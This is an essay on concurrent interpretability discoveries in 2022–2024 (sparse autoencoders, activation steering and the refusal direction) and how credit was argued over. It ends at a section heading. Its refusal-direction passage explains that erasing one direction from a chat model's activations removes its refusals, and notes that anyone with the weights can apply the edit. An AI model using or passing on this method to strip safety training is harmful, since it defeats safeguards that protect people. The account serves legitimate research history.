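# Concurrent discoveries in interpretability research, 2022–2024, and how credit was shared

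## The three techniques and where the research was published

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups working on language models reached similar results within months, and sometimes weeks, of each other. This happened with three techniques. The first is the sparse autoencoder, a tool for extracting readable concepts from a model. Researchers around the non-profit EleutherAI and a team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both published on it in the autumn of 2023. The second is activation steering, in which researchers change what a model writes by adding a vector to its internal state. Several teams described versions of it under different names. The third is the refusal direction, a single direction inside a chat model that governs whether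 it declines a request. Much of this work first appeared in forum posts and web articles and reached peer-reviewed proceedings months later or not at all, so who came first depends on what counts as publication.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each one. We can treat each list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, one vector per token passes through all the layers, and each layer reads from it and adds its own result. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It has several hundred dimensions in small models and many thousands in large ones.

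Neurons that respond to only one thing, such as French text, seem to be rare in language models. Most respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for concepts in directions instead, which are particular mixtures of many neurons. In the classic example, from word embeddings (vectors that represent single words), subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". A property of the input that a model represents as a direction is called a feature, though the term has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and committed to none, though they wrote with one in mind: a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large model would dedicate a neuron.

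Their paper addresses a puzzle that follows from this picture, which is that models seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores the extra concepts by letting the directions overlap.

A small example shows how that can work. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to keep track of three features. It could give two of them an axis each and drop the third. It could also point three arrows of length 1 at equal angles, 120 degrees apart:

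- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

An input that contains A at strength 2 produces the activation (2, 0). Multiplying the activation by a feature's arrow, number by number, and adding up the results gives the reading for that feature. The reading is 2 for A and −1 for both B and C, although neither B nor C is present. This false signal is called interference. The ReLU, a very common component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero, which corrects the readings to exactly 2, 0 and 0.

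If the input contains both A and B at strength 2, the activation is the sum of the two arrows at that strength, (1, 1.73), and the readings are 1, 1 and 0. The right features show up, but at half their strength. If all three features are present at strength 2, the arrows cancel, the activation is (0, 0), and all three readings are 0. So the trick works well as long as features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs.

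Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn this arrangement on their own. They trained networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With two dimensions and five features that were usually present, a network kept the two most important features on separate axes and ignored the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network represented more of them at overlapping angles, which a network without the ReLU never did. To measure how much room each feature got, they divided its squared length by the sum of its squared overlaps with every feature, including itself. For the triangle above, that is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension per feature. In a larger run with 400 features and 30 dimensions, they found triangles, pairs of opposite arrows (half a dimension per feature), tetrahedra (three quarters) and pentagons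 (two fifths). They suspected that some of this geometry was specific to the toy model, and they thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

If real models do something similar, anyone who wants to interpret them has to find the directions first. Elhage and colleagues described three options. Researchers could train models that avoid superposition, with some loss of performance, look for the directions after training without changing the model, or combine the two approaches. They noted that the second option is close to dictionary learning, a standard computer science problem in which the goal is to find a set of vectors such that each data point is a sum of only a few of them.

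### Finding directions and using them

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does this dictionary learning. The researcher runs a large amount of text through a language model, saves the activations at one place in it, and trains the autoencoder to reproduce each activation after passing it through a middle layer. That layer is usually much wider than the activation, and a penalty during training keeps most of its units at zero for any given input. The network can then reproduce each activation only by combining a few stored directions, which make up the dictionary. Researchers then work out what each direction stands for, mostly by looking at the texts that activate it. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer, and found that a very simple autoencoder worked. They reported this in *Taking features out of superposition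 with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from Conjecture, a London AI safety company. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the activations of real language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. So did Anthropic's team, which acknowledged the earlier interim reports and trained dictionaries of between 512 and about 131,000 directions on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer.

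To make a steering vector, a researcher starts with a concept and looks for its direction. Usually the researcher records the model's activations on two prompts, or two sets of prompts, that differ in one respect, such as friendly and hostile text. The researcher then subtracts one set of activations from the other and adds the difference to the residual stream at a chosen strength while the model generates text. The model's weights don't change. In the triangle, adding B at strength 2 to the activation (2, 0) gives (1, 1.73). An input containing both A and B would produce the same activation, so the later layers process it as they would if B had been in the text. Alexander Turner and co-authors described the method in a forum post in May 2023. That October, Andy Zou and co-authors proposed the name representation engineering for a wider programme of reading and changing concepts in a model's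 activations.

Developers train chat models to obey ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced these refusals to one direction in each of 13 openly available chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They found candidates for this refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. When they erased the chosen direction from the residual stream, the model stopped refusing harmful instructions, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Erasing a direction also changes the readings for any directions that overlap with it. In the triangle, removing B from the activation (1, 1.73) leaves (1.5, 0.87), which brings the reading for B to 0 as intended but raises the reading for A from 1 to 1.5. The overlaps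 can be far smaller in a space of several thousand dimensions, which fits with the report by Arditi and colleagues that their edit had minimal effect on the models' other abilities. Anyone with access to a model's weights can therefore use the edit to remove its refusals.

The techniques share vocabulary, but their procedures differ. An autoencoder produces thousands of unlabeled directions, and researchers guess at the labels afterward. In steering and the refusal work, researchers start with a label and look for one direction that matches it. Two groups using different methods could still find much the same vector, and one disagreement about credit is whether that would count as the same discovery.

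### Four kinds of publication

The quickest way to publish was to post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where people concerned with the risks of advanced AI share and debate research. Researchers post when they are ready, without peer review, and readers criticize the work in the comments. The posts varied widely in how finished they were. Conjecture labelled its report interim in the title. The sequel, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, was a link to a set of slides, with a warning that the update was "very small and scrappy". Another post, *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, was mainly meant to give others working code, because the original code was proprietary.

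The forums suited independent researchers, staff of small organisations and especially participants in MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors for a few months. Andy Arditi and his co-authors did the refusal research in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort under Neel Nanda, who led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Their forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, was explicitly a preview of a paper to come. The preprint by Cunningham and colleagues also lists MATS among its affiliations, along with EleutherAI, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research.

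Anthropic's interpretability team published on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The site's founders wanted to publish interactive articles, with diagrams that readers can manipulate, and would earlier have sent them to Distill, an online journal that specialised in these. Distill had gone on hiatus, so, according to the site, they followed the example of the researcher David Ha and built web pages for their projects. The site's long articles look like journal papers but are longer. Journal referees do not review them, but some received another form of review. For *Toy Models of Superposition*, the authors invited comments from outside researchers with whom they had already discussed preliminary results, and printed them below the article. Commenters at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reported that they had reproduced some of the main plots. Most referees do not do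 this much, but the authors chose whom to ask.

That arrangement also matters for credit because, in a field this small, some outsiders learned of an article's contents well before it was published. Spencer Becker-Kahn, one of the commenters, wrote that he had replicated key graphs after seeing preliminary results.

The Thread also carries short informal bulletins called *Circuits Updates*. In the January and April 2024 issues, Anthropic's team asked readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks "for a few minutes at a lab meeting". Some items are early reports of work the team expects to publish in full. Others are minor points it will probably never write up, so a bulletin may be the only record of who noticed something. The bulletins can still be detailed. The January 2025 issue gives a complete recipe for training sparse autoencoders, including the loss function, the starting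 values and a batch size of 32,768. One of its six authors is Hoagy Cunningham, who is listed first on the EleutherAI group's 2023 preprint.

Both these circles and the universities share work as preprints, usually on arXiv, a server at Cornell University that accepts papers after light screening and without peer review. Academic groups post there routinely. Forum authors tend to do so once a project has grown into a paper, and Anthropic also posted a copy of *Toy Models of Superposition* there. arXiv logs each version of a paper, which helps anyone reconstructing a sequence of events. The refusal paper, for example, was first submitted on 17 June 2024 and last revised on 30 October. A web page, by contrast, can change while its date stays the same. The Thread's version of *Toy Models* is dated 14 September 2022, but its related work section now discusses Conjecture's autoencoder experiments,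 which followed the original publication.

Peer review in machine learning happens mostly at large annual conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. Several referees review each main-track submission over a period of months. Workshops at the same conferences have less demanding standards and decide faster, so authors often present a paper at one while they wait for a main-track decision. Cunningham and colleagues presented the EleutherAI group's paper at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 before it appeared in the main proceedings of ICLR in 2024. Arditi and colleagues presented the refusal paper at an ICML workshop before NeurIPS accepted it.

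Author lists can change between versions of a paper. The refusal post has five authors and the preprint seven. The ICLR proceedings list Robert Huben first on the autoencoder paper, so Cunningham and colleagues (2023) and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) are the same paper, with the same authors and title. A reader who sees both in a bibliography could easily take them for two papers.

### Priority and multiple discovery

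Such coincidences are old, and the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1910–2003) gave the standard account of them. Priority is recognition for having made a discovery first. A multiple discovery, or "multiple", is one that several scientists make independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) included both nearly simultaneous discoveries and cases where someone unknowingly repeats a discovery made years before. Independence is therefore essential and timing is secondary. A group that unknowingly repeats a ten-year-old result from a neighbouring field has made a multiple discovery in Merton's sense, but two groups that publish in the same week after exchanging drafts have not.

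Merton thought multiples were normal. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the same problem. He could cite a list of about 150 cases that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled in 1922, and scholars had kept rediscovering the idea itself for centuries. In a 1961 paper, which the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he went further and proposed that all discoveries are multiples in principle, even those that only one person seems to have made. This is hard to test, since one can always suppose that somebody else would eventually have made the same discovery. By 1963 he had cautioned that historians see the people who solved a problem but rarely know how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many researchers it takes to make a discovery likely.

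Merton also defended duplication against funding bodies that saw it as waste. A finding announced only once can go unnoticed, and a second, independent announcement makes others more likely to take it up. It is also evidence that the finding is true, although he remarked that people have arrived independently at errors too.

Multiple discoveries are painful for the scientists involved because science rewards originality above almost everything else, and they learn that years of their work were "only" a rediscovery. Science also expects them to be modest, so they fight over priority while denying that they care about it. Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biographer writes that a scientist had no interest in priority, a priority dispute will follow a few pages later. One of his examples comes from a book that quotes Harvey Cushing describing the surgeon William Halsted as indifferent to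 such matters. About twenty pages later, the book prints a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated all of a rival's work by five or six years.

Merton traced several habits to this pressure, including secrecy in the early stages of a project and a steady stream of premature publications meant to support a later claim to have been first. Interim reports and previews may be examples of the second habit. But people also post unfinished work because they want criticism or think it useful to others, and outsiders can't tell these motives from a wish to stake a claim.

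The table below lists the main publications in the three cases in order of appearance. Some papers have more than one row because they came out in several venues.

| Date | Authors | Venue | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues | Transformer Circuits Thread | Superposition in toy models |
| December 2022 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (Conjecture) | Forum post | Sparse autoencoder |
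| May 2023 | Turner and co-authors | Forum post | Activation steering |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | arXiv preprint | Sparse autoencoder |
| October 2023 | Zou and co-authors | arXiv preprint | Representation engineering |
| October 2023 | Anthropic's interpretability team | Transformer Circuits Thread | Sparse autoencoder |
| December 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | NeurIPS 2023 workshop | Sparse autoencoder |
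| 27 April 2024 | Arditi and colleagues | Forum post | Refusal direction |
| May 2024 | Huben and colleagues | ICLR 2024 | Sparse autoencoder |
| 17 June 2024 | Arditi and colleagues | arXiv preprint | Refusal direction |
| July 2024 | Arditi and colleagues | ICML 2024 workshop | Refusal direction |
| December 2024 | Arditi and colleagues | NeurIPS 2024, main track | Refusal direction |

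## Four views of who deserves credit

People argued about priority as this work came out, mostly in the comments on forum posts. The most relevant threads are under the steering post by Turner and co-authors in May 2023 and the refusal post in April 2024. Nobody in either thread set out a theory of credit. Commenters usually wanted the authors to discuss a particular paper or thought such requests were unreasonable, and they gave general reasons for their positions. Those reasons, with some from elsewhere, amount to four views, and several people held parts of more than one.

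### Credit goes to the first full paper

Dan Hendrycks, who posts as Dan H and directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, argued in both threads for the conventions of academic machine learning. In 2023 he searched the steering post for a comparison with other researchers' December 2022 paper on editing models' weights and found only a sentence in a footnote. The paper he found missing in 2024 was on representation engineering, and he had co-written it with Zou. He therefore had a stake in the second thread, but he had made much the same argument a year earlier, when he had none.

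Hendrycks wrote that a related work section, where authors compare their results with earlier ones, "helps busy readers quickly identify if this work is meaningfully novel". He had seen a good number of papers in the previous year that steered models with similar arithmetic. He doubted that many forum readers had, and he expected the post to look especially novel to them. He denied that his point was pedantry or gatekeeping. In his view, the section becomes essential once an area has more papers than readers can keep track of.

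Another commenter pointed out that the weight-editing paper hadn't been first either, since users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been adding and subtracting weights since October. Hendrycks replied that papers take months to write up, so "it is not obvious who was first in all senses". He said the usual convention is to go by the date a standard-sized paper first appears on arXiv. He predicted that without this rule there would be an arms race, with "everyone spamming snippets before doing careful, extensive science".

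Suppose two groups have the same idea at the same time. One spends six months on controls and comparisons, while the other posts a page of text and a plot within a week. If the second group gets the credit, the careful group will also post a quick, short result next time. This would start a race to publish, and Merton blamed that pressure for premature publications.

Hendrycks repeated the argument in 2024, warning of "a race to the bottom" in which researchers claim priority with daily notes. This time he allowed that authors could leave out the literature review if they didn't expect anyone to cite the post. But the refusal post invited citations under the words "Citing this work", and he thought that authors who do this must mention related work. The steering post had also ended with a ready-made bibliography entry. His point about inviting citations seems to me the most persuasive part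 of his case, because it only requires authors to be consistent about what they have published.

In an earlier thread he had written that he strongly favoured putting the forums' best content on arXiv, so he was not trying to keep forum authors out of the academic literature. His rule of thumb was that a post that took less than 300 hours of work probably doesn't belong on arXiv. Another commenter agreed and described papers that had begun on the forum. One had received 7 citations in its first year and 50 more since.

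A rule based on arXiv dates gives an awkward result in the sparse autoencoder case. It favours Cunningham and colleagues, who wrote that they were building on an earlier forum post, Conjecture's interim report. A defender of the rule could answer that priority and citation are separate matters, and that Conjecture was cited. This position is coherent, but it credits the discovery to someone other than the people who first showed that the method worked on artificial data, who receive only a citation.

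arXiv is also harder to use for some people than for others. Hendrycks himself told forum authors that arXiv was more likely to accept work in standard conference formatting than an automatically exported blog post. He was discussing a study by Neel Nanda of grokking (a network's sudden shift from memorising examples to solving the general problem), which had apparently run into trouble there even though one of the moderators liked its content. A university group with a template and a supervisor would rarely have this problem. An independent researcher might lose weeks to it.

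### Forum posts are drafts

Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator who writes there as Raemon, suggested in the 2023 thread that people think of posting as "submitting to a journal" rather than as publishing a finished paper. On this analogy, an author who misses a reference hasn't broken a rule. A commenter points it out, as a referee would, and the author revises the post.

In the thread, Hendrycks asked for a more thorough related work section and said ten or more works was usual. Oliver Habryka, a moderator, counted about ten in the section and its footnotes. Daniel Filan guessed that an odd formatting break had made the section seem to end early, and Hendrycks confirmed it. Turner explained that he had put some references in footnotes so that readers would reach the results sooner. He moved nearly all of the related work into an appendix and added a paragraph on the weight-editing paper.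 A journal's referees might have asked for the same changes, but their review would have taken months and nobody else would have seen the exchange.

People who use this system value it mainly for its speed and openness. One commenter, who had moved to LessWrong from neuroscience, called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". The same commenter argued that experts discuss journal articles in private, while anyone can read the discussion below a post. Another called LessWrong "a forum, not a journal" and therefore thought it silly to hold its posts to a journal's standard.

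In the 2024 thread, the argument turned to how thoroughly a post should credit earlier work. A commenter from outside the research group, who had written an earlier post on steering models past their refusals, agreed that a paper on the subject should cite representation engineering, but said that "people should be free to post research updates" without a complete literature review. The commenter added that many similar posts and papers had come out at around the same time, including several on refusal. An author who had to find and compare them all before posting would post much later or not at all. Anthropic asks readers for a similar allowance in *Circuits Updates*.

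Habryka also questioned whether academics meet the standard themselves. He described the related work section of a paper Hendrycks had co-written as a list with perhaps half a sentence on each entry. Hendrycks answered that the depth of a comparison should depend on how close the earlier work is. He said another of his papers spent around half its length comparing its method with the two nearest ones. I think both were right, because readers learn little from a long list of names, and closely competing work deserves a fuller comparison.

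The draft view depends on two assumptions that don't always hold. One is that somebody with the right knowledge will comment and be listened to. A second critic in the 2023 thread doubted this, writing that LessWrong should worry that Hendrycks was the only one raising the point, and that other experts had stopped bothering because of the reception he was getting. In 2024, Hendrycks posted a comment on Zou's behalf asking for a citation, and its score quickly fell to −18. The authors did add a related work section within days, but readers' votes had done nothing to encourage it.

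The other assumption, that readers treat a post as a draft, clearly didn't hold for many readers of the steering post. Thomas Kwa called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen. A reading group at DeepMind discussed it as they would a paper, and some members were confused that it wasn't on arXiv. A journal manuscript usually has few readers until peer review is finished, but a post can have its largest audience in the first week, before anyone has corrected it, and those readers may never come back for the revised version. Arnold conceded something close to this when he wrote that LessWrong lacked a good way to mark finished work. He thought the posts selected as the best in the site's annual review came closer to that.

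### Much of the work adapted older ideas

The second critic also complained that the steering post presented a familiar idea as a new one. Researchers had already done a lot of work on controlling models by changing their activations or weights, much of it on image models, and this critic saw all of it as variations on one theme. Researchers can find a direction by training or by simple averaging, which is roughly one step of training. They can change activations or weights, and an idea that works for one usually works for the other. The model can handle images or text. The critic thought it respectable that Turner and co-authors had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use they cared about, but objected that they had called the result "a new way of interacting with LLMs".

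The post did contain that phrase. In the discussion of earlier work, the authors also claimed, more carefully, that they were not the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to its activations but were the first to do it without using an optimisation procedure to find the vectors. Readers who read only the main text would have seen only the larger claim. How important the smaller claim is depends on how much one cares about the optimisation step, and the critic cared very little about that step.

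Hendrycks asked how well the community as a whole could notice progress posted outside the forum, if academics with no particular interest in existential risk had published something similar to the work Kwa admired. In a later thread about backdoors (hidden behaviours planted in a model), one commenter complained that the community gives a topic far more attention once a group associated with effective altruism takes it up.

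Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made the general criticism a few months before the steering post, in his forum series *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He argued that interpretability researchers in AI safety were a small, rather isolated community that had reinvented or renamed ideas from elsewhere in machine learning. One example was superposition, which he connected to older research on "entangled" representations.

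In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe identified four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". The strictest covers only research that makes causal claims about how a model works, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The term can also refer to the community that grew up around AI safety, or to the whole field of interpretability. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of language models before that community formed, and Saphra and Wiegreffe traced the confusion over the term to a divide between the two groups. Such a divide would make accidental rediscovery more likely, since people who use different terms and read different venues won't easily find each other's papers.

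Some people inside the community agreed. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* (2026) revisits its author's draft from late 2022, which argued that missing citations led forum researchers to rederive the same results. The essay gives two examples from that period. Nanda's forum post on how a small network does modular arithmetic had no related work section. John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds will settle on similar concepts, cited physics and statistics but left out similar research in machine learning. Some forum authors disliked related work sections because they felt forced to share credit with academics. The essay's author found this silly, since a good related work section often explains why the existing academic work is bad.

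By 2026 the same author was much less enthusiastic about requiring related-work sections. While reviewing for conferences over the years, the author had found that many researchers misrepresent the papers they cite or seem to have read only the abstracts. Language models have since made it easier to produce these sections without reading anything. Junior researchers often lack the skills to get through a literature quickly, and requiring the section doesn't teach them those skills. Academic conventions are therefore less likely to cure the insularity that Casper described, since an arXiv paper with a long reference list may be no better informed than a forum post with a few citations.

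*Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* also argues that critics who dismissed AI safety work as "already done in 1985" were generally wrong, although the older literature often held useful ideas. The same caution applies to the critic of the steering post, who admitted to partly guessing about the literature on controlling text generation. Any two methods look like variations on one idea if they are described loosely enough, so anyone who claims that a result is old should name the earlier paper and say what was in it.

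### Parallel results are replication

The Anthropic and Cunningham teams didn't quarrel, though they had much more reason to than anyone in these threads. They had spent months on the same autoencoder method and published within weeks of each other. In October 2023 Robert Huben, one of Cunningham's co-authors, compared the two teams' work in a forum post, *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. He credited Conjecture's interim report with setting the direction for both, though he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. He believed each team had been "pleasantly surprised" to learn of the other, and described the coincidence as "a form of replication".

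Huben made no claim in the post about who was first, although his team could have made one. He wanted to help readers compare the methods and perhaps make it easier to combine them. He warned that he had not asked Anthropic to check his account and might have misrepresented some of its work. An early commenter asked for more posts in the same format.

There is a good scientific argument for this attitude. Interpretability researchers often judge a result partly by eye, for example when they decide that a direction "means" Arabic text, and a single team can fool itself. A similar finding by a second team with a different model and different code is more reassuring than another experiment by the first team. Merton made the same point about duplication in general.

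The habit spread a little. In March 2024 a forum author reported on sparse autoencoders trained on a small model that plays the board game Othello. Another team commented that it had done the same analysis, with extremely similar results, and no longer needed to write it up. The author was glad of the confirmation and suggested that the team publish a short list of differences instead, citing the reception of Huben's comparison. The exchange was friendly, but mutual acknowledgement is easier when both teams already have a paper out. Unless the second team followed that advice, its work survives only as a comment under someone else's post, which hardly anyone will cite and no hiring committee will see.

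A reply to Huben's post took the coincidence as a sign that the field had entered a period of multiple discovery, with many teams "racing for low-hanging fruit". The commenter was mainly concerned about the pace of AI research. If no one team is critical, slowing research down would require stopping all of them. A fierce dispute over credit is also hard to justify if someone else would have found the result within a month, because being first then gave everyone else the result only about a month sooner.

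A short forum note, *Is machine learning in a period of multiple discovery?*, develops the same picture, comparing researchers to a hungry crowd in an orchard who all go for the nearest fruit. Its author found no evidence for this. The only test, a plot of Wikipedia's list of multiple discoveries, showed them becoming more common as the population grew, with no distinct periods. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, since the list contains only the cases that somebody noticed and added. The author advises researchers to look further afield, because someone will soon make the most obvious discoveries. This advice is hard to reconcile with Huben's attitude. If duplication is valuable as replication, the field needs some people to keep working on the same problems, and it will have to give them some credit for doing so.

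### Where the views part

The first two views are closer than the tone of the threads suggests. In an edit to the comment he had posted for Zou, Hendrycks accepted that leaving out a citation "isn't a big deal" if LessWrong is a place for rough drafts. He objected to drafts that also serve as citable papers. Most of his opponents agreed that a finished paper should discuss the most closely related work. The two sides still disagree about what credit authors owe in an informal post, particularly one that asks for citations, and how soon they must correct an omission.

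Which date counts is a matter of convention, and the choice can change who came first. For sparse autoencoders, Conjecture came first if forum posts count, but Cunningham and colleagues did if only arXiv preprints count. The choice makes no difference in the refusal dispute, because Zou and co-authors' preprint came out six months before Arditi and colleagues published in any form.

The dispute over refusal is about whether the two groups found the same thing. Zou's side held that adding a direction to strengthen refusal and subtracting it to remove refusal demonstrate the same result. The commenter who had worked on the problem earlier listed six ways in which the new post went further. Every view of credit depends on the answer, because claims about priority, citation and replication all presuppose that the results match. Nobody in the threads offered a general test for whether two results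 match.

Independence matters most to people who value parallel work as replication, because two teams' agreement is weaker evidence if one had read the other's drafts or both had copied an error from a common source. It matters much less under a rule that rewards the first full paper. Novelty matters under all of these views. If researchers on image models had already done the essential work by 2016, the teams of 2023 were competing for credit for adapting it to language models, and less credit depends on the order in which they published.

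## Sparse autoencoders: how independent were the two groups?

Cunningham and colleagues posted their preprint on 15 September 2023. On 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the same method worked on a model at Anthropic. Huben described the coincidence as a form of replication. How strong this replication is as evidence depends on how independently the teams worked, and they were less independent than Huben's description suggests. Both teams listed the people who had commented on their drafts, some of them discussed the work in public, and Anthropic's paper includes a detailed statement of who did what. The contacts can be traced through these sources over most of a year.

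### The method they shared

A sparse autoencoder works in two steps. The encoder converts an activation x into a list of coefficients c, one for each direction in the dictionary. The decoder adds up the directions in those amounts, which gives an approximation of the activation, written x̂. Cunningham and colleagues used a very simple version:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is a direction of length 1. Multiplying M by x takes the reading for every direction at once, b raises or lowers each reading by a fixed amount, and the ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Mᵀ is M with its rows turned into columns, so the decoder uses the same directions as the encoder. Training adjusts M and b in small steps to reduce the loss:

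loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a number α that the researcher chooses. This penalty makes the autoencoder sparse.

The triangle of features from the first section shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the dictionary holds the three arrows A, B and C, the activation is (2, 0) and b is zero. The ReLU leaves coefficients of 2, 0 and 0, so the reconstruction is exactly (2, 0) and, with α at 0.1, the loss is 0.2. Now suppose that b is 1 for A and 2 for each of the others. The coefficients become 3, 1 and 1. Equal amounts of the three arrows cancel out, so the reconstruction is still exactly (2, 0), but the loss rises to 0.5. Only the penalty makes the loss lower for the solution with one active feature, which is the one a person could interpret.

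The penalty also distorts the answer a little. Setting b to −0.05 for A lowers its coefficient to 1.95, which makes the reconstruction slightly wrong but reduces the loss to 0.1975. With α at 1, the best coefficient is 1.5, and once α reaches 4 it is 0, so the autoencoder misses a feature that is present. Sharkey raised this problem in a later comment under Conjecture's report, saying he expected the method to underestimate coefficients systematically. A reader who had thought L1 penalties were exactly right for the job changed their mind after working through a similar one-feature example.

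Anthropic's autoencoder has the same two terms in its loss and a slightly more flexible structure. In the same notation, with E for the encoder's matrix and D for the decoder's, it is:

c = ReLU(E(x − d) + b)

x̂ = Dc + d

The vector d is a fixed offset that the autoencoder subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The more important change is that E and D are separate, or "untied", matrices, whereas Cunningham and colleagues tied them. With untied weights, the direction that detects a feature can differ from the one that represents it.

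This matters when two features lie close together. Suppose P is at (1, 0), Q is at (0.8, 0.6), and an input contains only P, at strength 1. A tied encoder gives 1 for P and 0.8 for Q, even though Q is absent. Setting b to −0.8 for Q would correct this, but would also cut the value for a real Q from 1 to 0.2. An untied encoder can instead measure Q along (0, 1.67), which gives 0 when only P is present and 1 when only Q is. Bricken and colleagues found something like this in their trained autoencoders. Where several dictionary directions were similar, the matching encoder directions were further apart.

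### Contacts before the papers

*Toy Models of Superposition* presented dictionary learning as one of three possible ways to deal with superposition. Conjecture's researchers took it up within three months. To test it on artificial data, they chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as features, and added up a few at a time to make activations. They made some features more common than others and some likely to occur together, as is probably true of real features. Then they trained an autoencoder on the activations. To compare its dictionary with the original directions, they matched each original direction to the most similar learned one and averaged the similarity scores, where 1 means identical.

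The autoencoder recovered nearly all the true directions over a wide range of penalties, with α from about 0.03 to 0.3, and still did well with dictionaries up to eight times too large. This surprised Conjecture's team, who had thought an autoencoder might reconstruct the data perfectly well from the wrong directions. They mentioned that "a couple of other researchers" working on the problem had not found the result obvious either.

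Their attempt on a real language model, a small six-layer transformer, was much less successful. They could not tell whether the autoencoder had found anything like true features, because their diagnostic plots looked too different from those for the artificial data. They also estimated, very tentatively, that the model represented more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because many people had read too much into it despite the caveats.

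The first person the Conjecture team thanked for comments on its draft was Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper. In an appendix, the team also tested an idea from a 2022 paper of his, that autoencoders trained to remove noise learn sparse features, and in the comments below the report Sharkey mentioned Bricken's ideas for a better way to compare dictionaries. According to the contributions statement in Anthropic's paper, Bricken "initially implemented and advocated for sparse autoencoders" in that project. This makes him the closest link between the two projects, but the statement doesn't date his first autoencoder, and it is quite possible that he had one running before he read Conjecture's draft.

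A comment from Tristan Hume, who led an early version of Anthropic's project, supports that possibility. He wrote under Conjecture's report that his team had been "working on very similar things at Anthropic recently", also with autoencoders. He said Anthropic had its own measure of how well a dictionary matched the true features and its own way of choosing the starting values. Its artificial data was simpler than Conjecture's, with no correlations and all features equally common, and it had also tried small networks trained on images of handwritten digits. It had not looked at several of the signs Conjecture used to judge whether a dictionary was the right size, such as the number of units that never activate. A team that had just picked up the idea from the report is unlikely to have had its own measure, its own initialisation and disappointing results on real data. Sharkey replied that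 he was excited to see the results when they were ready.

From then on, both sides must have known about each other. Hume's comment was also public, so anyone who later picked up Conjecture's method from the report could see that Anthropic was working on it.

Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs were two of the people who picked it up. (Riggs also publishes as Logan Smith, and Anthropic's paper cites him under that name.) In 2023 they repeated the artificial-data experiment with their own code, and Sharkey answered their questions. Their post, *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, mentions that Bricken, at Anthropic, and another researcher, Adam Shai, had also replicated the result. So they knew well before either paper appeared that someone at Anthropic had the method working. This makes it harder to accept Huben's belief that both teams were pleasantly surprised to find the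 other working along similar lines. But repeating a toy experiment is a small job, and they may well have been surprised at how far Anthropic had taken it.

About two weeks later, Cunningham described the same pair's work on a six-layer model with a residual stream of only 32 dimensions in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*. Conjecture had meanwhile done a similar experiment with 16 dimensions. When Cunningham compared dictionaries of different sizes, some directions turned up almost unchanged in a larger dictionary, and the rest were no more similar to anything in it than random vectors would be. The recurring directions were encouraging because they were less likely to be accidents of one training run.

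The second replication also explained why the best value of α in Conjecture's plots kept rising with the size of the dictionary. Conjecture had divided the L1 penalty by the number of directions, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on each coefficient, and α had to double to compensate. A reader named Charlie Steiner had suspected this from the plots alone and asked about it in the comments. Sharkey confirmed it, but thought at the time that the division was practical. The replication dropped the division and illustrated its effect with a diagram by Huben. Sharkey later credited Riggs, from memory, with identifying the problem.

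In July the group moved to Pythia-70M, a public model from EleutherAI. Riggs reported on one of its layers in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. In *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, Cunningham found the features easier to interpret than several alternatives. Anthropic's team read these posts as they came out or soon afterwards, and its paper discusses each of them. When the September preprint appeared, most of its argument had been public for two months.

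### What Cunningham and colleagues found

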